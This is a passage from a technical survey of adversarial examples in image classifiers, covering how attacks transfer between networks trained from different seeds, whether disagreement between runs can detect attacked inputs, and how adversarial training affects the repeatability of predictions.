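where $d_2$ is the second network's attack distance. If both networks have the same attack distance and $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, the perturbation has to be five times as long as the shortest one that fools the first network. Like the earlier formula μ/g, this treats the margin as linear.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured transfer between networks that differed only in their seed. Using images that both networks classified correctly, they counted how many of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled the other. The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained with either SGD or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Lengths are measured in the $L_2$ norm.

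| Attack | Transfer, SGD | Length, SGD | Transfer, Adam | Length, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% | 0.41 | 3.7% | 0.28 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 0.27 |
| PGD, budget 8/255 in $L_\infty$ | 89.9% | 1.41 | 98.2% | 1.43 |

DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary and stops when it crosses it. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, κ sets how far the wrong class's logit must lead. With κ = 0, the attack also stops at the boundary and its examples almost never transfer, but with κ = 30 it goes much further, and most of its examples transfer on networks trained with SGD.

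High confidence in the fooled network does not make an example transfer. Networks trained with Adam gave the wrong class a lead of 30 after a perturbation of only 0.27, presumably because their logits change more steeply. Only a quarter of those examples fooled a second network. PGD uses most of its perturbation budget even when a smaller perturbation would be enough, and its examples transferred well under both training methods.

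We can use the SGD figures to estimate roughly how similar the weak directions are. The perturbations with κ = 30 were 5.6 times as long as those with κ = 0, and most of them transferred. By the formula above, $\cos\theta$ must be at least about 0.18 for most images. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The runs' weak directions are therefore much more alike than chance would make them, though they may still be far from identical.

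Transfer also depends on the design of the network. PGD examples transferred only 59% of the time between two SGD-trained copies of VGG11, an older image classifier.

### Where the shared directions come from

Researchers have compared networks with different initial weights since at least *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which measured how well attacks transferred between two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared the gradients of two networks that differed in their initial weights and found them somewhat correlated at the same test image. As an attack moved an image away from its starting point, the second network's loss began to rise soon after the first's. Attacks transferred less well between adversarially trained networks.

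In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) measured the angle between the adversarial perturbations of two networks after each training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, before either network's accuracy started to improve. Because the two networks started from independent random weights, the alignment presumably comes from what they share, such as the data and the architecture.

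Another explanation concerns the distance between boundaries. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues found that the distance from an input to one network's boundary is, on average, greater than the distance between two networks' boundaries in the same direction. An attack that just crosses one boundary might then stop short of the other, but an attack twice as long should usually cross both. The networks that Ravikumar and colleagues trained with Adam don't fit this well. The κ = 30 attacks were 1.9 times as long as the κ = 0 attacks, but only 25% of the κ = 30 attacks transferred.

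Tramèr and colleagues also estimated that adversarial directions around an image span about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant part of this space. Paiton and colleagues dispute the method because it requires directions at right angles to one another but then clips pixel values to the permitted range, which changes the angles. When they applied the same clipping to 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly at right angles.

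Their own measurements nevertheless support the idea that an attacker has many directions to choose from. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A perturbation of length 0.25 reduced this to 1.9% in the most harmful direction and to 10.5% in the tenth, which was at right angles to the first nine. With so many directions almost equally harmful, small differences between runs could change which one needs the shortest perturbation. The best attack on one network could then be mediocre against another, even if both are weak in much the same region.

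### One digit and ten networks

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, emphasise the differences between runs. They consider all the networks that one design and one training set could produce from different seeds, and define an uncertainty region as a connected set of images on which at least two of these networks disagree. Every image in such a region has a flip rate above zero. Like ambiguity, the regions a researcher finds can only grow with the number of runs.

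Shu and colleagues trained ten copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. They chose a test picture of the digit 1 and used it to attack the first network in several ways. Every resulting image fooled that network, and they then tried the images on the other nine.

| Attack on the first network | Wrong label | Lowest and highest success on the other nine | Average success on the other nine |
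|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| BIM, $L_\infty$ | 7 | 0% | 0% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 1–55% | 28% |
| Momentum Iterative | 0 | 62–100% | 82% |
| NewtonFool | 2 | 62–100% | 92% |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels by the same amount in one step, each in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. Momentum Iterative is the MI-FGSM attack described earlier. The Pointwise attack changes a few pixels to pure black or white, and NewtonFool gradually lowers the probability of the correct class.

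Shu and colleagues then sampled the space around these examples. For each attack, they found the range of values that each altered pixel took across the adversarial images. They drew 1,000 images in which the pixels with the widest ranges varied within those ranges and the other pixels kept their original values.

The FGSM box fooled the first network 91.5% of the time and never fooled the others. The Carlini–Wagner box never fooled the first network, even though it came from an attack on that network. It fooled five of the others 65% to 100% of the time. In the Pointwise box, every network made errors on at least 48% of the images. Shu and colleagues conclude that each clean image is surrounded by small "cracks", some of which fool a single network while others fool them all.

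They found similar differences elsewhere. With five fully connected networks, Carlini–Wagner examples made from a picture of a 5 fooled only the network they targeted. With five MobileNets on CIFAR-10, examples made to get an airplane classified as a deer fooled the target network every time, one other network 88% of the time, and the remaining three never.

### How much does the digit prove?

These experiments show that some adversarial examples don't transfer between seeds, but not how common this is. Shu and colleagues write that they studied many images, but they show detailed results for only four. The many adversarial versions of each image are also similar to one another. If a second network fails on one version, it will probably fail on similar ones, so a hundred versions of one digit image provide much less evidence than a hundred different digit images.

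Ravikumar and colleagues' results may explain part of the pattern. Carlini–Wagner examples that stop at the boundary rarely transfer, while an attack that keeps raising the loss can move an image far enough past the boundary that other networks misclassify it too. The BIM result is harder to explain because BIM closely resembles PGD, whose examples usually did transfer. The attack software may have searched for the smallest budget that worked, which would have left the BIM images close to the boundary too.

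The ten LeNets may also not be comparable. Their error rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.5%, and the network under attack had one of the highest. The rates also fall almost steadily from the first network to the last, which would be very unlikely if the runs were independent and numbered arbitrarily. This pattern would be expected if each network had continued training from the previous one, but the paper describes ten models retrained with different seeds.

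Some of the published distances are impossible on the stated scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the $L_2$ distance between two images can be at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ for MNIST and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ for CIFAR-10. For the Momentum Iterative examples, the paper gives a mean of 38.8, a minimum of 43.76 and a maximum of 43.30, so the minimum is above the maximum and the mean is below both. For the airplane, the distances run from 225 to 288.

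Even the possible values are surprisingly large. The Carlini–Wagner examples have a mean distance of 9.7, whereas Paiton and colleagues reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 1.8% with perturbations of length 2. Without a reliable scale, we can't tell whether Shu and colleagues' attacks were small enough to provide any evidence about attack distance.

They conjecture, beyond what their experiments show, that the regions where networks disagree or fail together have fewer dimensions than the space of images, like sheets of paper in a room, and have a total probability of zero. This would explain how a network can be highly accurate even though every image is surrounded by adversarial examples.

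The regions where networks disagree can't literally have zero volume if the networks have continuous logits, as LeNet does. Suppose one network labels an image "1" with a logit lead of 0.5, another labels it "7" with a lead of 0.3, and neither lead can change faster than 10 per unit of distance. Neither label can change within 0.03 of the image, so the networks disagree throughout a small ball around it, which has positive volume in any number of dimensions. The regions could still occupy a tiny share of the space, which would be enough to explain the high accuracy.

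The boxes don't support the conjecture either. They have fewer dimensions than the full space because Shu and colleagues chose to let only some pixels vary. Paiton and colleagues found boundaries close to ordinary images throughout large, continuous subspaces, and the distance to those boundaries grew smoothly as the researchers added directions. They consider this evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

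### Do scattered perturbations mean separate weaknesses?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* that each network has "its own vulnerable spots". They trained networks with the same architecture from different initial weights, attacked them all in the same way, and plotted how each attack changed two randomly chosen input values. The points were widely scattered, although the networks had similar accuracy and similar resistance to attack. The experiment does not show how often an attack made for one network also fools another.

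A plot of two input values can look scattered even when the perturbations have much in common. Suppose each network's perturbation is the sum of a shared part and a private part of equal length, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two perturbations then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is high enough for an attack of twice the minimum length to transfer. But in any one pixel, the private parts would typically scatter the points about as far as the shared part moves them, so a reader could easily miss the shared direction.

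The defence that Wang and colleagues built on this idea offers better evidence. They split a network into two blocks and trained 30 versions of each from different initial weights. The defence picks one version of each block at random for every input, so an attacker has to fool many possible networks. On CIFAR-10, PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded 51.1% of the time. It succeeded even less often when the attacker made the examples on one fixed combination of blocks and then tried them on the randomly switching network.

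This is well below the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues found between two ResNets at the same budget. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong label. Networks may be weak in the same direction but give different wrong labels there. Wang and colleagues' base network was also much less accurate, at 79%, and the versions of the second block learned to work with every version of the first, so the combinations weren't independent training runs.

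### Variance at the perturbed image

Attackers who want to fool an unknown network often attack several known ones together. Averaging the gradients keeps the direction that the networks have in common, while their individual directions partly cancel. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.2, an attack based on one network must be 5 times the attack distance to transfer. With the average gradient of ten networks, the cosine with a new network's gradient rises to about 0.38, and the attack needs to be only 2.6 times the attack distance.

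*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relates this kind of attack to how much predictions vary across networks. It defines an adversarial example's transferability error as the amount by which its average loss, over all the networks that training might produce, falls short of the highest average loss that any example within the budget could reach. The attacker therefore wants an error near zero.

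For an output $f$, a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and the squared loss, the average loss at the perturbed image $x'$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x')-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x')-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\, f(x')$$

The first part measures how wrong the average prediction is, and the second measures how much the networks differ. Increasing either one raises the average loss, so Yao and colleagues advise attackers to combine networks that are easy to fool and differ from one another.

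A higher loss doesn't always mean that more networks fail. Suppose the correct label is 1 and a network is wrong if its output is negative. If every network outputs −0.2, all of them are wrong, and the average squared loss is 1.44. If half output 0.6 and half output −1, the average output is still −0.2 and the loss rises to 2.08, but only half are wrong. Variance hurts the attack here because the average output is wrong. It helps the attack when the average output is correct. For example, if every network outputs 0.2, none is wrong, but if half output 1 and half output −0.6, the average is the same and half are wrong.

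Variance also played a small part in the experiments. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets and used groups of them to attack a separate ResNet-18. As the attack took more steps, its success and the loss both rose, but the variance was only about a tenth as large as the loss. When they added more networks to the attack on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth of the part of the loss due to the average prediction. The 54 networks differed in design, in the transformation of the training images and in the penalty on large weights, so the variance didn't come from different seeds alone.

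The theorem also doesn't apply to the variance at the original image. In the earlier example of a classifier with 1,000 unused inputs, run-to-run variance is zero before an attack on one run and positive after it. Using the theorem to predict transfer therefore requires measuring the variance on the perturbed image.

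## Can disagreement between runs reveal an attacked input?

Disagreement between training runs can reveal an attacked input if the attacker fitted the perturbation to one network and stopped soon after crossing its decision boundary. It is much less useful if the attacker moves the input further past the boundary or fits the perturbation to all the networks together.

Using variance to detect attacked inputs differs from using it to forecast which clean inputs will be easy to attack. A detector measures variance on the input it receives, which an attacker may already have changed, and has no clean copy for comparison.

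### The detection rule

The operator trains several networks that differ only in their seed and runs every incoming input through all of them. Each input's score measures the spread of the networks' predictions, using a measure such as the variance of the predicted probabilities or the mutual information, and the operator flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 1% of clean inputs exceed. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that score above the threshold.

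The simplest test uses two networks and flags any input that they label differently. Its false-alarm rate is how often the networks disagree on unattacked inputs, which was 10.7% for Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks. Using a threshold on probabilities can lower this rate, but the false alarms will still fall mostly on borderline and unfamiliar inputs, whose predictions already vary between runs.

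The rule should work because an attack on one network partly exploits details that the other networks don't share. In the earlier example of a classifier with 1,000 unused inputs, both runs have a margin of 1.5 before the attack. Doubling the shortest attack on the first run lowers that run's margin to −1.5 but the second run's only to 1.40. The first run then assigns the correct class a probability of 0.18, while the second assigns it 0.80.

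We can estimate how well the two-network rule would do on real images from the transfer rates that Ravikumar and colleagues measured between ResNets with different seeds. Whenever an adversarial example fools the first network but not the second, the labels differ and the rule flags it. Carlini–Wagner examples that stopped at the boundary fooled a second SGD-trained network only 3.9% of the time, so the rule would catch at least 96% of them. PGD examples with a budget of 8/255, which go well past the boundary, fooled the second network 89.9% of the time, which guarantees a detection rate of only 10%. (The true rate could be higher, since two fooled networks may give different wrong labels.)

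### Early detectors used dropout

Early detectors mostly measured the spread of predictions with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017. It rejected a CIFAR-10 picture if the variance across dropout samples exceeded 0.02, and it caught 96% of adversarial examples with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

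Smith and Gal asked in 2018 which measure of spread separates attacked inputs from clean ones. They hypothesized that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data place few constraints on the network. Mutual information should be high in those regions, because networks that fit the data equally well can still disagree there. Entropy should be high there too, but it is also high for ordinary ambiguous images, so an entropy-based detector would raise more false alarms.

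They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using a pre-trained ResNet with new final layers and 20 dropout samples per image. The clean set included photographs with random noise added, since a useful detector shouldn't flag harmless noise. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

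| Attack | Label changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum Iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient (one step) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Only mutual information differed in the expected direction, and it was a weak detector. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, its AUC of 0.73 would correspond to detecting only about 7% of attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection may have been weak partly because Smith and Gal applied dropout only to the new final layers, so most of the network never varied.

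The AUC of 0.07 in the entropy column means that attacked images nearly always had lower entropy than clean ones. A detector that flagged unusually confident predictions would have had an AUC of 0.93 against the same attack, well above the figure for mutual information. This detector would work only because the attack kept raising the probability of the wrong class after the predicted label had changed, and an attacker could evade it by stopping sooner.

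### Why separately trained networks might do better

Dropout samples all come from one set of trained weights, so an input crafted to attack those weights affects every sample. Networks trained from different seeds can end up with very different weights, and their errors on strange inputs should have less in common. Smith and Gal saw some evidence of this on MNIST. A single dropout network confidently labelled some meaningless images as digits, with little spread across its samples. When they pooled samples from a small ensemble of dropout networks with different initial weights, the spread increased for some of these images.

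They judged this improvement by eye from a two-dimensional map of the images, and the detection rates in the table are for a single dropout network. The results therefore suggest that an ensemble would detect unusual inputs better, but they don't include its detection rate or show how well it would detect attacks on the whole ensemble.

### Attacking the ensemble

Feinman and colleagues' detector failed within a year. According to Ledda and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack evaded it 98% of the time by changing the label while keeping the variance below the detection threshold. The attack needed a notably large perturbation. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues described an attack that made the model assign over 95% probability to a wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than on the original input.

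A short calculation shows why separate training doesn't prevent this. Suppose that $K$ networks all have the same margin and slope at an input, and that the gradients of any two have a cosine of $c$. If the margins are linear, the shortest perturbation that flips all $K$ labels is longer than the shortest one that flips a single label by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,c}}$$

With $c = 0.2$, roughly the lowest value consistent with the transfer rates for SGD-trained ResNets, this factor is 1.7 for five networks and 1.9 for ten. The factor never exceeds $1/\sqrt{c} \approx 2.2$, no matter how many networks the operator adds.

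To escape a detector based on variance, an attacker has to keep going after every network's label has flipped, until the networks are confident again, because predictions vary most near the boundary. Variance is the same at equal distances on either side of the boundary. For example, if the margins have a standard deviation of 1 across runs, average margins of 4 and −4 give the same variance in probability. The attacker can therefore restore the original variance by moving every margin as far below zero as it was above. This perturbation is twice as long as one that only flips the labels, and for an ensemble of five it is 3.3 times the single-network attack distance.

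For Ravikumar and colleagues' SGD-trained networks, the shortest attacks had an average length of 0.18, so this would take about 0.6. Their PGD examples with the common budget of 8/255 were more than twice as long, averaging 1.41. Keeping the seeds secret may not help enough. An attacker who trained ten substitute networks would need about 5.3 times the length of the shortest attacks, or 0.95, to do the same to networks they had never seen, which is still below 1.41. These are rough figures from a linear approximation, but they suggest that an ensemble can make small attacks harder without stopping attacks at the usual budget.

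### Measured attacks on uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can reduce the spread. In their scenario, the attacker can do harm without changing the label. A doctor might examine a scan closely only when the system reports high uncertainty, so an attacker who lowers the uncertainty of a doubtful prediction could keep the doctor from checking it carefully.

One study compared dropout with an ensemble of five networks trained from different random initial weights, using attacks on CIFAR-10 ResNets with perturbations of up to 8/255. Two of the attacks lowered the uncertainty without reducing accuracy. Another pushed the average prediction towards a wrong class. During that attack, the variance rose while predictions were crossing the decision boundary and then fell, as expected from the margin argument.

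At the full budget, all the attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to about $10^{-6}$, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. A variance of $10^{-6}$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.001 in probability. This is typical of clean pictures that every network classifies with great confidence, so no practical threshold would flag the attacked ones.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was the least robust of the methods they tested. The difference between variances of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$ is weak support for this, because the variance of a probability shrinks as confidence grows. With the same spread in logits, raising the predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the variance about a hundredfold. Dropout at test time probably makes predictions less confident, so the ensemble's logits may have varied as much as dropout's. A detector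 would also need a different threshold for each method.

Another experiment avoids part of this problem by ranking inputs within each method. The researchers mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen, and rejected the most uncertain pictures first. Without an attack, every method tended to reject the unfamiliar pictures first. When the researchers attacked the unfamiliar pictures with a large enough budget, the ensemble began to reject the CIFAR-10 pictures first. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of more than five networks might resist better, but it would need more computation.

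### Do adversarially trained networks keep their uncertainty?

Adversarial training offers some protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, tested 23 publicly available classifiers trained to resist label changes. For each image, they raised the prediction's entropy as far as they could within the budget, then lowered it as far as they could from the same starting point. The difference between the two entropies is the uncertainty span, and a small span means an attacker has little control over the entropy.

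For 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average entropy span at a budget of 8/255 was between 0.34 and 0.92, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. The remaining classifier had a span of 0.15, but that figure is marked as unreliable because the classifier's design can hide the gradients that the attack needs. For the eight ImageNet classifiers, at 4/255, the averages ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91. An attacker could therefore still change the entropy substantially.

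For two networks that label every pixel of an image, the average span was 0.25 with adversarial training and 2.64 with ordinary training, out of a possible 3.04. The networks also had different designs, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

Their explanation is that adversarially trained networks are less confident to begin with. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability $z$ and that an attacker can shift the predicted probability by $\beta$. In an idealised two-class model, the loss under attack is smallest when the network predicts

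$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the network predicts 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. An attacker who wants a confident prediction then has to lower the entropy by more. Resistance to label changes also limits attacks that raise the entropy, because with two classes entropy is highest at the decision boundary.

The protection varied between networks when Ledda and colleagues attacked pictures from unfamiliar classes to make them look familiar. For five of six networks, the AUC for telling these pictures from ordinary ones by their entropy fell from about 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 at a budget of 8/255. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than guessing.

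All these results concern the entropy of one network's prediction, not disagreement between runs. Ledda and colleagues explain that most publicly available robust networks are single models with fixed weights, so there was no spread between predictions to attack. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks could behave differently, because its networks can each have low confidence and still agree.

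### Randomized ensembles and weak tests

A randomized ensemble relies on a similar assumption, that one perturbation can't fool several networks at once. For each input, the system picks one network at random and uses its prediction, so its robust accuracy is an average over the networks. Published gains in robustness were large until researchers designed attacks specifically for these systems.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a basic flaw in the standard test: it used the perturbation that most raised the average loss over the networks, which may fool none of them. Suppose a picture crosses one network's boundary if it moves 0.9 to the right and another's if it moves 0.9 upwards, and the budget is 1. Following the average gradient moves the picture diagonally, by 0.71 in each direction, and both networks stay correct. Moving it only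 to the right would fool one network, and therefore the system half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack considers the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found even larger errors with AutoAttack, a popular package of standard attacks. They placed a small image-processing network in front of each classifier, and this network hid the gradients from the attack. An attack that bypassed the network broke the system easily. The table combines results from both papers for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

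| Randomized ensemble | Robust accuracy, weaker test | Robust accuracy, stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-20s, the second trained on attacks against the first | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| Three ResNet-20s trained to have different weaknesses | 43.4% | 14.9% |
| Three classifiers with front ends | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| Three adversarially trained networks of different designs | 64% | 29% |

In the first row, the ensemble was worse than its first network alone, which had a robust accuracy of 45.7%. In the third row, a single classifier with a front end scored 41.0% under AutoAttack and 15.2% under a stronger attack that bypassed the front end. Choosing at random among three such classifiers raised the AutoAttack score by about 50 points, but it raised the score under the stronger attack by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

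Each network in the second row withstood about 87% of the attacks made for another, so disagreement would have exposed most attacks on a single network. But an attack on all three together reduced their average accuracy to 14.9%. A detector that does well against attacks on one network can likewise fail against attacks on the whole system, including its uncertainty score, so researchers need to test it against those too.

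Networks that differ only in their seed gave little extra protection. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained eight ResNet-20s from different seeds, each with a robust accuracy of about 62% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Choosing among all eight at random raised robust accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Boytsov and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-18s without adversarial training, and ordinary PGD reduced the ensembles' accuracy from 92% to 2%. This means all three networks must have been wrong on at least about 94% of the images. They may have predicted different wrong labels, so a detector could still have caught some of these attacks, but neither paper measured this.

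Attackers who can't compute gradients did worse. An attack that only observes the output probabilities reduced a single ResNet-18 to 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left the ensemble of three at 76%. The random choice of network makes the outputs noisy, which misleads an attacker who searches by trial and error. An operator who always averages the outputs of the same networks would lose this benefit.

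### What a flag is worth

The only clear false-alarm rate in these studies is 1%, for Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. The detector's usefulness depends on whether attackers know about it. Suppose 1,000 of every million inputs are attacks. At a detection rate of 96%, the detector flags 960 attacks and 9,990 clean inputs, so about 9% of flagged inputs are attacks. That could be acceptable if a person can check each flagged input. If attackers know about the detector and evade it 98% of the time, it flags only 20 attacks along with the same 9,990 clean inputs.

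Passing the detector lowers the chance that an input is an attack from 0.1% to 0.004% if attackers are unaware of the detector, but only to 0.099% if they know about it. Low variance therefore provides almost no evidence that an input is safe when attackers are informed. Informed attackers do need larger perturbations, which may be easier to notice by other means.

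## Does training for robustness make predictions more repeatable?

Training for robustness doesn't reliably make predictions more repeatable, and in several experiments it made them less so. If run-to-run variance and adversarial fragility had a single cause, weakening that cause should reduce both, so these experiments provide a stronger test than a correlation does. Researchers can train networks to resist attacks and check whether predictions vary less, or make predictions more repeatable and check whether the networks become harder to attack.

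Adversarial training complicates the test because it changes several things at once. An input's chance of error depends on μ/σ, the mean logit margin divided by its spread between runs, while its attack distance is roughly μ/g, the margin divided by its slope. In an invented example, ordinary training gives an input μ = 6, σ = 2 and g = 60, so about 0.13% of runs get it wrong and the attack distance is 0.1. Adversarial training lowers the slope to 4, but also lowers μ to 2 and σ to 1. The attack distance rises to 0.5, but 2.3% of runs get the input wrong. Real adversarially trained networks do tend to be less confident, so an input could plausibly become both harder to attack and less stable.

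### Leaving out one training example

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, asked how often a prediction about one person depends on whether somebody else was in the training data. For a training set $S$, they define the leave-one-out unfairness of an input $x$ as

$$\max_i \; P\big[h_S(x) \neq h_{S\setminus i}(x)\big]$$

where $h_S$ is a network trained on all of $S$ and $h_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$. One of their networks, trained on US census data, predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman had a high income. When they retrained it without a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry, it predicted the opposite.

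The researchers kept the initial weights fixed and switched off GPU nondeterminism, then removed 100 training examples, one at a time. They counted an input as unstable if any removal changed its predicted label. On the census data, about 10% of inputs were unstable with ordinary training and about 25% after adversarial training with PGD. On a set of German credit applications, the share nearly tripled from about 7%. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean inputs against stability under attack, had a similar effect. Overall, the number of unstable inputs roughly doubled. The partial exception was a set of brain recordings, where TRADES raised the share but PGD training did not.

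Lower accuracy may explain some of the increase, since networks that make more mistakes usually disagree more. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training raised the error rate from 8.9% to 21.2%. On the census data, however, the error rate rose only from 15.8% to 17.7%, while the share of unstable inputs grew two and a half times. Black and Fredrikson suggest that adversarial training can make the decision boundary more sensitive to individual examples, because it penalises inconsistent predictions in every direction around each one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

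This experiment varies the training data, not the seed, but the two changes may have similar effects. Leaving out an example changes the batches that the network trains on, and training amplifies small differences. With ordinary training, changing the seed affected a similar share of inputs to removing an example. The share was larger on Fashion-MNIST and the German data, and smaller on the census data and brain recordings. It is reasonable to expect adversarial training to increase seed instability too, but the experiment doesn't measure that. Like ambiguity, its count of unstable inputs doesn't reflect how often a label changed, so it can't show how much the variance rose.

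Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's predictions for them. It had little effect on the stability of predictions on most datasets, while adversarial training usually made them less stable. These results are weaker than the "opposite effects" Black and Fredrikson describe in their abstract. They applied smoothing after training, so it left the network unchanged, and averaging over a small neighbourhood can't undo a large shift in the decision boundary.

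They reported accuracy only on clean inputs, so we can't compare the loss of stability with the gain in robustness. They also used fewer noisy copies than strong robustness guarantees require.

### Variance that rises and then falls

The effect of adversarial training also depends on its strength. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained image classifiers with $L_\infty$ perturbation budgets from zero to 20/255. For each budget, they split the CIFAR-10 training images in half, trained a network on each half, and compared the two networks' predicted probabilities on test images to measure the variance of the predictions. The rest of the squared error is the bias, which measures how wrong the average prediction is.

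As the perturbation budget used in training grew, the variance on clean images rose and then fell. It peaked near the budget at which the networks could no longer fit all the perturbed training images, defined as more than 2% training error under attack. The bias rose throughout and made up most of the error. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on ten ImageNet classes.

A likely explanation is that a network close to this limit can only just fit its training images, so its predictions depend heavily on which images it received. With a larger budget, it can't fit them all, and individual images matter less. Its predictions become more repeatable but worse on average.

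Yu and colleagues also measured robustness by attacking each network separately. Under strong attacks, both bias and variance fell as the training budget grew, so total error fell too. Increasing a small budget therefore made the networks more robust but their predictions on clean images less repeatable, whereas increasing a large budget improved both.

Other changes to adversarial training improved both repeatability and robustness. Extra unlabelled images reduced the variance on clean images and the error under attack. Stopping training early also reduced the variance, and earlier studies had found that it improves robustness. In Jordan's experiments with ordinary training, by contrast, longer training made predictions more repeatable.

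The rise and fall in variance may come from the training data rather than the seed. Yu and colleagues found it even in adversarially trained logistic regression, where training minimises a convex function, which has no separate local minima for different runs to settle in. If each run reaches the minimum, changing only the seed should make almost no difference, so the variance must come from the data. The same could be true of much of the variance in their neural networks.

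Changes in confidence could also produce this pattern. The table shows an invented input at three strengths of adversarial training, with the spread of the probability approximated as $p(1-p)\,\sigma$.

| Mean logit margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Probability of the correct class | Standard deviation of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.052 |
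| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.024 |

The spread of the margin falls at each step and the label almost never flips, but the spread of the probability rises and then falls. Yu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a measure based on cross-entropy, which is also sensitive to this effect, but less so. Measuring the spread of the logit margin would show how much of the rise and fall comes from changes in confidence.

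When Yu and colleagues added fresh random noise to every batch, the variance rose and then fell, as it did with adversarial training, but it rose throughout when they added noise only once, before training began. They call the first method randomized smoothing. Black and Fredrikson use that name for noise added after training, so the two results don't conflict.

### Repeating adversarial training with a fixed seed

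*DEVIATE* (Pham, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that repeats a training procedure and runs statistical tests on the results. In their case study, the researchers trained a 32-layer ResNet eight times on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by the one-step attack FGSM. They kept the seed fixed, so the runs should have differed only through nondeterministic computation.

| Network | Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
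|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Clean | 87.8% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | FGSM | 93.6% | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Wide ResNet | Clean | 91.4% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Wide ResNet | FGSM | 96.2% | 0.4 | 1.1 |

If errors on the 10,000 test images were independent, the standard deviation of the ResNet's accuracy across runs would be at most about 0.33 points on clean images and 0.24 on perturbed ones. The measured values are two and seven times as large, respectively, so some runs must have produced better networks than others.

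This doesn't show that adversarial training caused the variation. Pham and colleagues cite an accuracy gap of up to 1.9 points between 16 ordinary runs of a 56-layer ResNet, which is close to the 2.0 points here. The networks and numbers of runs differ, and a spread in accuracy doesn't show which individual predictions changed.

These networks were also probably not robust. They were more accurate on the perturbed images than on clean ones, which can't happen under an effective attack, since an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The networks had probably learned to exploit the pattern that FGSM adds to images. Their accuracy against PGD appears to be below 0.1% in the published table. The case study is therefore a good reason to repeat adversarial training several times, but it doesn't test whether robust networks give more repeatable predictions.

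### Do robust networks become alike?

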